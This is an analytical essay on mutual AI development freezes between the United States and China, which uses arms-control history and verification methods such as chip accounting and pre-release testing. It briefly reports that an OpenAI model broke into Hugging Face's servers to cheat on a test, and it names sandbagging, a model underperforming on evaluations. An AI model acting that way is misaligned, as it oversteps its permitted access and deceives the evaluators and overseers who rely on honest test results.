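Better algorithms change the result of a ceiling, because the usual proposal caps only the computing power used to train a model. Suppose half of each month's progress comes from larger training runs and half from better methods and data. Suppose also that the United States is already at the cap, and that 5 months of its 7-month lead over China come from computing power and 2 from better methods and data. Over a year, the United States still gains 6 months of progress from these. China gains the same 6 months, plus another 5 by building up to the cap, so the lead shrinks to 2 months. The cap removes only the part of a lead that came from computing power. It also halves American progress rather than stopping it, so it provides much less safety than a full pause would.

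Countries could still buy chips during a freeze on training. If the United States came out of a year's freeze with enough extra chips to advance at 1.5 a month while China advanced at 1, its lead would grow from 7 to 13 over the following year. If China had gained the chips instead, the lead would shrink to 1. American export policy therefore affects what a freeze is worth to each side. In January 2026, PolitiFact described a change that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, subject to a 25 percent tariff and a cap of half the volume sold to American customers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the American advantage in computing power would fall sharply if such chips went to China without restrictions.

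### Battleships at five to three

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a mutual freeze that set a ratio between the navies. The United States, Britain and Japan had been building battleships at great expense. When the conference opened in November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, offered to scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), some of them unfinished, and asked the others to make similar cuts. He wanted each navy to keep roughly its existing relative strength.

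Japan asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage. Its planners thought 70 percent would be enough to beat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, but 60 percent would not. But American codebreakers had read telegrams from Tokyo that allowed the Japanese delegates to settle for 60, and Hughes refused to go higher. The treaty gave the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each.

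Japan had reasons to accept third place. Its navy already took about a third of the national budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, believed that the United States could outbuild Japan in an open race. A fixed 60 percent was better than the share he expected without a treaty. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without those fortifications, their larger fleets would be much weaker near Japan. An AI freeze could perhaps compensate a laggard in the same way, by restricting what the frontrunner may do with its lead.

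The rivalry soon moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but not in number, so the navies built them right up to those limits. A cap on computing power would similarly shift competition to better algorithms. The London treaty of 1930 closed the cruiser loophole and gave Japan better ratios, including equality in submarines, but Japan's naval staff bitterly opposed it, and an ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had defended it.

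By 1934 Japan wanted what its negotiators called a common upper limit, the same total tonnage for each of the three largest navies. The United States and Britain refused, because they had fleets in other oceans and Japan could have concentrated its whole navy in the Pacific. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, well above the treaty's limit of 35,000.

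The freeze still prevented a battleship race for well over a decade, and Finke counts the treaty as a relative success. But the treaty ended because Japan came to resent the ratio that had made it acceptable to the United States in 1922. Japanese leaders had tolerated third place because they expected to do worse in a race, but their successors thought they could do better.

### Missiles and warheads

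In May 1972, the United States signed a freeze that allowed it fewer long-range missile launchers than the Soviet Union. The Interim Agreement, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), held each side for five years to roughly the launchers it had already built or started building. The combined limits on land and submarine launchers were 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

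The agreement was less lopsided than it looked. It did not limit bombers, of which the Americans had several times as many, or the number of warheads on each missile, where they led by about two to one. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, also pointed out that the United States had no plans to add launchers in those five years, while the Soviet Union was adding hundreds a year. The freeze therefore stopped only the Soviet buildup, and left the United States in a better position than it would have had without the agreement.

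Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, still thought the unequal numbers were dangerous. In September 1972 the Senate passed his amendment by 56 votes to 35. It urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to fewer intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to equal limits, with each side allowed a combined total of 2,400 launchers and bombers.

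That was more than the United States had at the time, so equality required a ceiling high enough to allow an American build-up. The same could easily happen with AI. If a frontrunner will not accept a lower limit than its rival and a laggard will not accept a permanent gap, they can always agree on a common ceiling well above what either has now, but that does little for safety in the meantime.

The most instructive part of these talks for AI is their failure to freeze multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested MIRVs in flight in August 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970. The Soviet Union had tested nothing comparable. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge Nixon to propose a mutual halt to new deployments of strategic weapons.

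The two governments exchanged offers that spring, but each proposed terms that suited its own position, and neither offer led to an agreement. The Americans, who had done much of their testing, proposed to ban further tests and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let them learn what the Americans already knew.

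The American lead lasted about five years. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Its missiles were larger, and its heaviest could carry up to ten warheads, compared with three on the American Minuteman III. American strategists then spent years worrying that Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully."

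He may not have thrown away a real chance. Moscow might have rejected any ban that did not let it keep testing, and American officials wanted MIRVs partly as insurance against Soviet missile defences. But the chance, if there was one, came while the United States was ahead and saw least reason to take it. Satellites could monitor test flights but could not count the warheads inside a missile, so a ban became much harder to verify once the tests had succeeded.

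### What the proposals would freeze

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Roussel and colleagues count more than 30,000 signatories. The pause would have set a ceiling at GPT-4's level, so developers who had not yet matched it, which then included every Chinese company, could have used the six months to catch up.

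The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, set the limit much higher. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban would allow both countries to keep competing for now. It would affect their relative positions later, when the frontrunner reached the limit first and had to stop. That effect would depend on who decided where the limit was, which the short statement doesn't specify.

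The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. As the seven-month example shows, the objection is sound against a moratorium by the United States alone. But it doesn't apply to a mutual one, and the statement did not single out any country.

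In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed a fuller design in a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the computing power used to train a model. It would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, to try to stop the progress in algorithms that a cap alone permits. According to Finke, the conditions for ending the restrictions include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence are effective, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under global monitoring.

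Finke starts from a similar cap and asks when to raise it. He imagines NATO members and China as signatories, and recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He takes the idea of settling details later from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone layer before committing themselves to cuts. Unlike that convention, his agreement would impose restrictions from the first day, because AI moves much faster.

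A fixed end date raises the problem of chip stocks again. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend the five years preparing. By the end, their relative positions might depend more on who had prepared better than on who led when the freeze began.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so four months' notice should let the signatories leave in time to stay ahead. Without such an outsider, he would include no withdrawal clause. Only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

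Four months' notice seems short if the concern is a rival inside the agreement. By Finke's figures, the fastest gigawatt-scale data centre now planned will take 12 months to build. A signatory that quietly finished one before giving notice could start training as soon as the four months ended. A rival that started building on the day of the notice would then need another eight months, which is longer than the American lead he assumes. The risk is smaller if both sides keep spare capacity, or if the agreement limits construction as well as training. Japan had to give two years' notice in 1934, but it was designing the *Yamato* before the treaty expired.

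The companies' own proposals are conditional. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. TRT World reported that, in the company's view, laboratories in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop together under rules everyone could check. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also read the proposal as collective and conditional.

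The following month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the American government to help "pace" the industry, according to Euronews (2026). An OpenAI model had just broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. According to Fortune (2026), the petition sought the government's involvement because a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. A state slowing down alone would run the same risk, but states have no government above them to petition.

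### What leaders have said

The public argument over a pause peaked in September 2026. On the 8th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). This case against pausing alone depends on a prediction about China.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When reporters asked President Trump about it the next day, he said the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen".

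ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes a post from the day after, in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. He linked restraint to being caught most directly in an earlier post about state regulation, where he warned that China would "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced the rules of 50 states, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* reported. His argument against slowing down is fairly plain, but he has not distinguished between an American pause and one that would bind China too.

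Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, according to a Global Times article that Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) republished. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and said it felt "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Amodei's essay made a mutual slowdown less acceptable to Beijing, because it came with a request to keep China behind. He accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*), but he also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026,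 *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

In the seven-month example, if both sides slow down but only the frontrunner can freely add chips, its lead grows. Amodei may well want the lead so that careful developers have room to be careful, but a government in Beijing that works this out has good reason to be wary, whatever his motives.

Chinese officials replied in general terms. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI. Commentators in the state press came closest to complaining that a freeze would fix China in second place. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American companies talked of slowing down to stop competitors from narrowing the gap, but he doubted that any would do it. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said in the article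 that Sputnik carried. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by the Global Times, noted that these companies were meanwhile speeding up spending on computing power and preparations to sell shares.

These articles are evidence of what Beijing is willing to let its press print, but they don't show what it would accept in a negotiation. Later remarks by Chinese experts were less about rank. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). A country that still has much to gain from AI could take this view even if it had no rival.

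Other Chinese voices sound more open to restraint. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), the computer scientist and investor Zhang Hongjiang said developers should put more effort into testing models than into extending what they can do. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI risks. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, called the claim that China would race on if the United States slowed down "complete BS". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

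Bessent's prediction could still be right, but it is untested, because neither government appears to have offered the other a freeze that would bind both.

### Why a frontrunner refuses

In the race models, the frontrunner has more reason than the laggard to join a mutual pause, so American reluctance needs explaining. The simplest explanation is that American leaders think the danger is slight. If Trump really believes that the predicted harms won't happen, he would see a freeze as giving up the benefits of AI without making anyone safer.

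A frontrunner may also expect to get further ahead. In an essay on American leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models. If success would bring an 18-month lead, the midpoint of that range, and failure would leave the two countries level, an official who cares only about the size of the lead should prefer racing to a freeze that keeps the lead at seven months when the chance of success is above 39 percent. If failure would leave the United States five months behind, the chance has to be above 52 percent. Rendall and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees an American victory, which is a reason to estimate the chance of success lower than American politicians do.

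If the great military and economic prizes lie well beyond today's systems, being seven months ahead of China in 2026 is worth little in itself, and a freeze would stop both countries before they reached those prizes. The lead might also lose some of its commercial value during a freeze. American companies charge more because their models are better, and Sputnik quotes a JPMorgan analysis that China is competing on "cost, openness and distribution". If American companies had no new models to sell, price would matter more.

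A frontrunner deciding whether to accept a freeze may also doubt that it will last. Secret work by rivals would reduce its lead, and a laggard dissatisfied with its place would probably press for a common ceiling, as Japan did in 1934. An official who expects either will compare racing with a freeze in which the lead shrinks, not one in which it is secure.

The naval treaty did win over one frontrunner, Britain, which had long had the world's largest navy. In 1922 it accepted equality with the United States because it could not afford to match the ships the Americans were ready to build and expected to lose its lead anyway. American leaders today, by contrast, expect to keep their lead in AI. "We're leading by a lot," Trump told reporters on the flight home from Ireland.

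## Evaluations and inspections: what a check gives away

A government that joins a pause or a testing agreement will want proof that its rival is complying. The best proof usually comes from looking inside the rival's facilities, where inspectors may see much more than the agreement covers. Inspections can therefore weaken a state's position relative to its rival, even if both sides comply fully.

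Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and think it is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons. Countries spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could often agree on the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save what the race would have cost. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

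### Enough to catch cheating, too little to help an attack

In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other tries to find out. For a deal to work, the inspecting state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. It must also learn so little else that it would rather keep the deal than attack the inspected state or out-build it.

If both states discount the future only slightly, cheating doesn't pay when

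[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *F*

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds before anyone can respond. *S* is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, which the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught, and *F* is the cost of the attempt.

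In an invented example, a deal bans a new weapon and saves 10. An attempt to build the weapon costs 1, has a 20 percent chance of success, and would gain the cheat 40 if it succeeded. Cheating isn't worthwhile if 2 + 8τ is at least 7, where τ is the chance that inspectors catch an attempt, so that chance must be at least 62.5 percent. If the deal only limits the weapon, and breaking the limit would gain the cheat 25, a 25 percent chance is enough.

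Suppose inspections also reveal where the inspected state's other forces are weak, and this information is worth 12τ to the inspecting state. If the inspecting state would break the deal for any gain above 6, τ can be at most 50 percent. The ban requires at least 62.5 percent, so no level of inspection suits both sides. A method that revealed information worth half as much would raise the upper limit to 100 percent and make the ban possible.

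Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. This result is slightly too optimistic for an AI pause, because a country that had stopped its own training would need time to restart. But it means that governments that don't trust each other can still reach an agreement if they find a way to check compliance without revealing too much else.

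Their clearest example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide a laboratory. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security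 or residences.

They conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003, which goes further than the evidence. In the months before the invasion, Iraq let a new team of UN inspectors into nearly every site they asked to see, and the United States invaded anyway. The case better supports the narrower point that a state may refuse an inspection even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. If China turned inspectors away from a data centre, an American official could not safely conclude that there was a secret training run inside.

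Countries do make agreements they can check from outside. Battleships take years to build in open dockyards, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections would have revealed its military weakness to France, which it had promised to defend against a German attack. Its First Lord of the Admiralty did not want the French to see the "bareness of the cupboard".

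Historians can seldom measure how much an inspection would have revealed, so they rely on what officials said at the time. But an official who opposed an agreement for other reasons could say that the inspectors would be spies. Offers of inspections can also mislead. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. A government that offers to open its AI laboratories to a rival may also be counting on a refusal. Two Cold War negotiations between the same rivals provide a fairer test, because one failed over inspections and the other succeeded.

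### Three inspections a year or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere leave fallout that other countries can collect, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the site of any suspicious tremor.

By early 1963 both sides had accepted inspections in principle and were arguing about how many to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and the United States, which had once asked for about 20, had come down to seven. Nikita Khrushchev said he had understood from American officials that about three would be enough, and the Americans denied it.

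A gap of four visits a year could matter a good deal. Suppose instruments record 70 suspicious tremors in a year, and six of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 24 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 48 percent chance. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would do better. Each extra visit would also take foreign officials to another part of the Soviet Union that Moscow had not chosen.

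A secret American paper of 1963 identified the main Soviet concern about inspections as military: inspectors might gather information that would help the United States destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. This fear was reasonable because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and so had more to lose if the Americans learned where they were. In 1959 it had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets, which suggests that it did not object to inspectors on principle.

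In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each could detect such tests without entering the others' territory. The treaty did not cover underground tests and provided for no inspectors. It greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

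### A scanner at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missile silos, but these missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed inspections at any time and in any place connected with missiles.

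The Soviet Union refused, and American officials slowly realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit plants that worked on radar and stealth technology. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because in theory the inspectors could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all.

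The hardest problem was a Soviet plant that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every canister, but would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25. American engineers instead designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate. It measured the second stage through the canister, revealing enough to identify the missile and almost nothing else. The Soviets still watched the scanner closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

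In August 1986, when the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces, the head of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the army's divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the army without much changing the balance of power.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had a much smaller job than inspectors of a test ban would have had in 1963. They could stand at a gate that both sides had agreed on instead of going wherever a tremor occurred. The secrets at risk also mattered less. By 1987 the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, and American satellites had been photographing its missile silos for decades. This fits Powell's argument that a rival's gain matters less when the rival cannot use it to win a war.

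The new leadership in Moscow is a rival explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. Vaynman herself argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The first round of talks also had other problems, and the Soviets walked out in November 1983 when new American missiles began arriving in Europe. The scanner alone would probably not have produced a treaty. But even under Gorbachev, the two sides were still arguing about inspections less than a month before the signing, when they had already settled which missiles to ban.

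The INF inspections were also limited to a set period, which ended in 2001. After that, each country had to rely on its own intelligence again. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, see the time limit as another way to reduce the security risk. But it also meant that no inspections were in place when the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and, in 2019, left the treaty.

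### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe ask why some technologies are much harder to control than others, when nearly all of them have both civilian and military uses. They examine 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and rate each one on how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

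If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is everywhere, a close look reveals more secrets.

| | **Few uses** | **Many uses** |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, artillery: states use their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970: the "dead zone" |

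In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections but consider them too risky to accept. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked that the American Space Shuttle be counted as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a full ban. It added that inspections close enough to help with verification might create an unacceptable risk, because satellites served so many military and civilian purposes.

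Nuclear technology is also hard to sort into civilian and military types, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it has few uses, and inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West Germany worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear companies, but it did not complain of any wider military danger. It accepted the inspections, partly because they would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

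Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because its civilian and military uses look the same, and because it will be part of so many other systems that any close inspection could expose those systems too. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they build, but admit that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

Their evidence doesn't quite cover AI. They count only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, partly to avoid biasing the results towards their theory. They describe AI as an "enabling technology for numerous other capabilities", so it might not have qualified under their own rules. Comparing AI with drones and cyber weapons is sensible, but it is an analogy. The category a technology belongs to can also change. In the early 1960s American analysts struggled to tell Soviet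 missiles from space rockets, but by the 1970s the problem had almost disappeared, because the Soviets were putting missiles in silos and launching larger rockets from well-known space centres.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and would not be integrated with the rest of the economy, which would put it in the easiest part of the table. They may be right about a secret state project with its own enormous data centre. Their argument is less convincing for the way companies build AI now, because the company that trains the most advanced model also sells it to banks and hospitals, and uses the same kinds of chips to train the model and to serve those customers. Compliance with an agreement on superintelligence would be easier to inspect if governments required such projects to use separate sites, though companies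 would have to accept the expense.

### Four ways to check an AI developer

According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as the ability to confirm independently how developers train a system, what it can do, and whether they have tested it properly. Some of these facts are much more sensitive than others, so how much an inspection gives away depends on what the inspectors check.

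| Check | What it can prove | What it exposes | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published results** | That a model has an ability | Little that the developer wants to hide | Yes |
| **Tests by a national institute** | What independent experts could get the model to do | Unreleased abilities, weak safeguards | Yes, at home and among close allies |
| **Counting chips and data centres** | Roughly how much training a country could do | Locations, total computing power | Partly |
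| **Access to weights or training records** | How a developer built the model, and whether it broke a rule | The developer's most valuable secrets | Not between rivals |

Publishing test results requires little of a developer. The results can prove that a model is able to do something, but they can't easily prove that it is unable to. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the difference between showing that a team of researchers exists and showing that no such team exists anywhere in the country. A developer also chooses which results to publish and which models to mention. Open weights make this check much stronger because a rival can repeat the tests, somewhat as satellites let states check each other's missile silos, but this works only for models that a company has released.

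A national institute can do better if the developer gives it a model before release. Its experts can choose their own questions and try to break the safeguards. Even so, they establish only a minimum for what the model can do, since someone more skilful might get more out of it. Harack and colleagues also list an unsolved problem called "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability on a test.

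Testing shows the tester what a developer's next model can do and where its safeguards fail. It also reveals what the tester knows. A detailed set of questions about nerve agents is itself dangerous, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep part of their tests secret. Cold War experience suggests that even friendly exchanges have limits. A study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing the more complex kinds of nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

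Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, limited in number, and can't be easily copied. Suppose an agreement bans training runs that use more computation than 100,000 chips can perform in 100 days. If inspectors know that a country has a million chips and can account for 950,000, the missing 50,000 would need 200 days to reach that limit. If they could account for 990,000, the missing 10,000 would need 1,000 days. Secret chip production would shorten these times, and better algorithms would let a country train a dangerous model with less computation than the limit assumes.

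Armed forces will not want a rival to know where all their chips are, because the rival could bomb or sabotage them. Harack and colleagues suggest placing the chips and monitoring equipment in sealed containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to a secret location. They also advise governments not to put AI data centres next to other sensitive equipment. Separating them costs little before construction and a great deal afterwards, so states could benefit from starting before they have any agreement to verify.

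A count of chips can't show what the chips are doing. To check that, inspectors need some access to the training itself, and Harack and colleagues propose a way to give it without handing over the model:

1. While a data centre trains a model, equipment in the chips or in the network computes short codes from the data and programs involved. The codes don't reveal the data, but they make it possible to detect a later substitution.
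2. The inspected state gives the codes to the other side.
3. It later loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together.
4. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the codes, runs the inspectors' secret tests, and releases only the results.

This has the same purpose as the scanner at the missile factory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. If each test returns only a pass or a fail, a thousand results reveal at most a thousand bits, so inspectors couldn't copy the model this way. They could still learn something valuable, such as whether the model can find flaws in a particular kind of military software, and the two governments would have to agree on which questions were fair.

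The main uncertainty is whether the equipment would withstand a determined intelligence agency. Some leading chips already have features for confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. Designing new features into chips would take years, and neither side could be sure what else a finished chip contained. Separate devices on the network would be simpler to inspect, and Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install them with perhaps only several months of focused work. Nobody has shown that these devices would work on a national scale.

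*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, so that detection doesn't depend on any single method. The layers include features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and information from staff, such as whistleblowers. If each layer had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation and all six worked independently, together they would catch it 95 percent of the time. The figure would be lower in practice, because a cheating government would try to defeat several layers at once.

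In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack still wrote that new tools "could" make AI governance credible without exposing secrets. For now, the United States and China can test each other's released models and estimate each other's computing power from satellite images, chip sales and espionage, but neither can prove to the other that it has no forbidden training run under way.

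The five-year estimate also depends on political will, which the trade-off tends to weaken. Governments have little reason to pay for inspection equipment while they think an agreement is impossible, and without the equipment it remains impossible. The United States avoided this problem with the INF scanner because the Pentagon asked a national laboratory for ideas in late 1983, soon after the talks had broken down.

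### What governments have promised and done

Governments have made more progress with tests by national institutes than with any other kind of check. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together, and later that year they examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In November 2024 an international network of such institutes was launched with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members have since run joint exercises to compare their testing methods. China was not a founding member and set up its own association for AI safety in early 2025.

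All three bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

| Body | New name | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Safety Institute** | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | More work on crime and national security, none on bias or free speech |
| **US AI Safety Institute** | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models, and American competitiveness |
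| **International Network of AI Safety Institutes** | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 | Focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator |

Governments have been better at testing models than at sharing the results or acting on them. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI then fixed. British testers also found more than a dozen weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse that year. Both groups were still testing in 2026, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2.

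Sharing has been less consistent. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. If so, membership of the network did not give the other allies access. Access seems to have depended on the trust and technical skill the British institute had built up, much as Ding's nuclear cases would suggest. Even in the United States, CAISI has not published everything, as Representative Khanna complained in August.

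Governments have done least to act on test results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from more than two dozen countries agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks by the next summit. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced none, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests. Such a power would delay releases, whereas testing alone delays them hardly at all, so one would expect a government worried about its lead to be reluctant to grant it.

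### Did a security remit narrow testing or protect it?

Critics of the new names say governments gave up part of the institutes' work. The British institute stopped working on bias and free speech. In March 2025, new instructions to outside researchers working with the American institute removed references to AI safety and fairness. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute in June, he said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

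The opposing argument is that the change of remit kept the institutes alive. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and no law specifically protected the American institute. An office that tested for cyber and biological weapons was easier to defend in his administration than one associated with regulation. A tester that does security work can also employ people who know about classified weapons research, and companies may be more willing to share an unreleased model with an agency that is used to keeping secrets.

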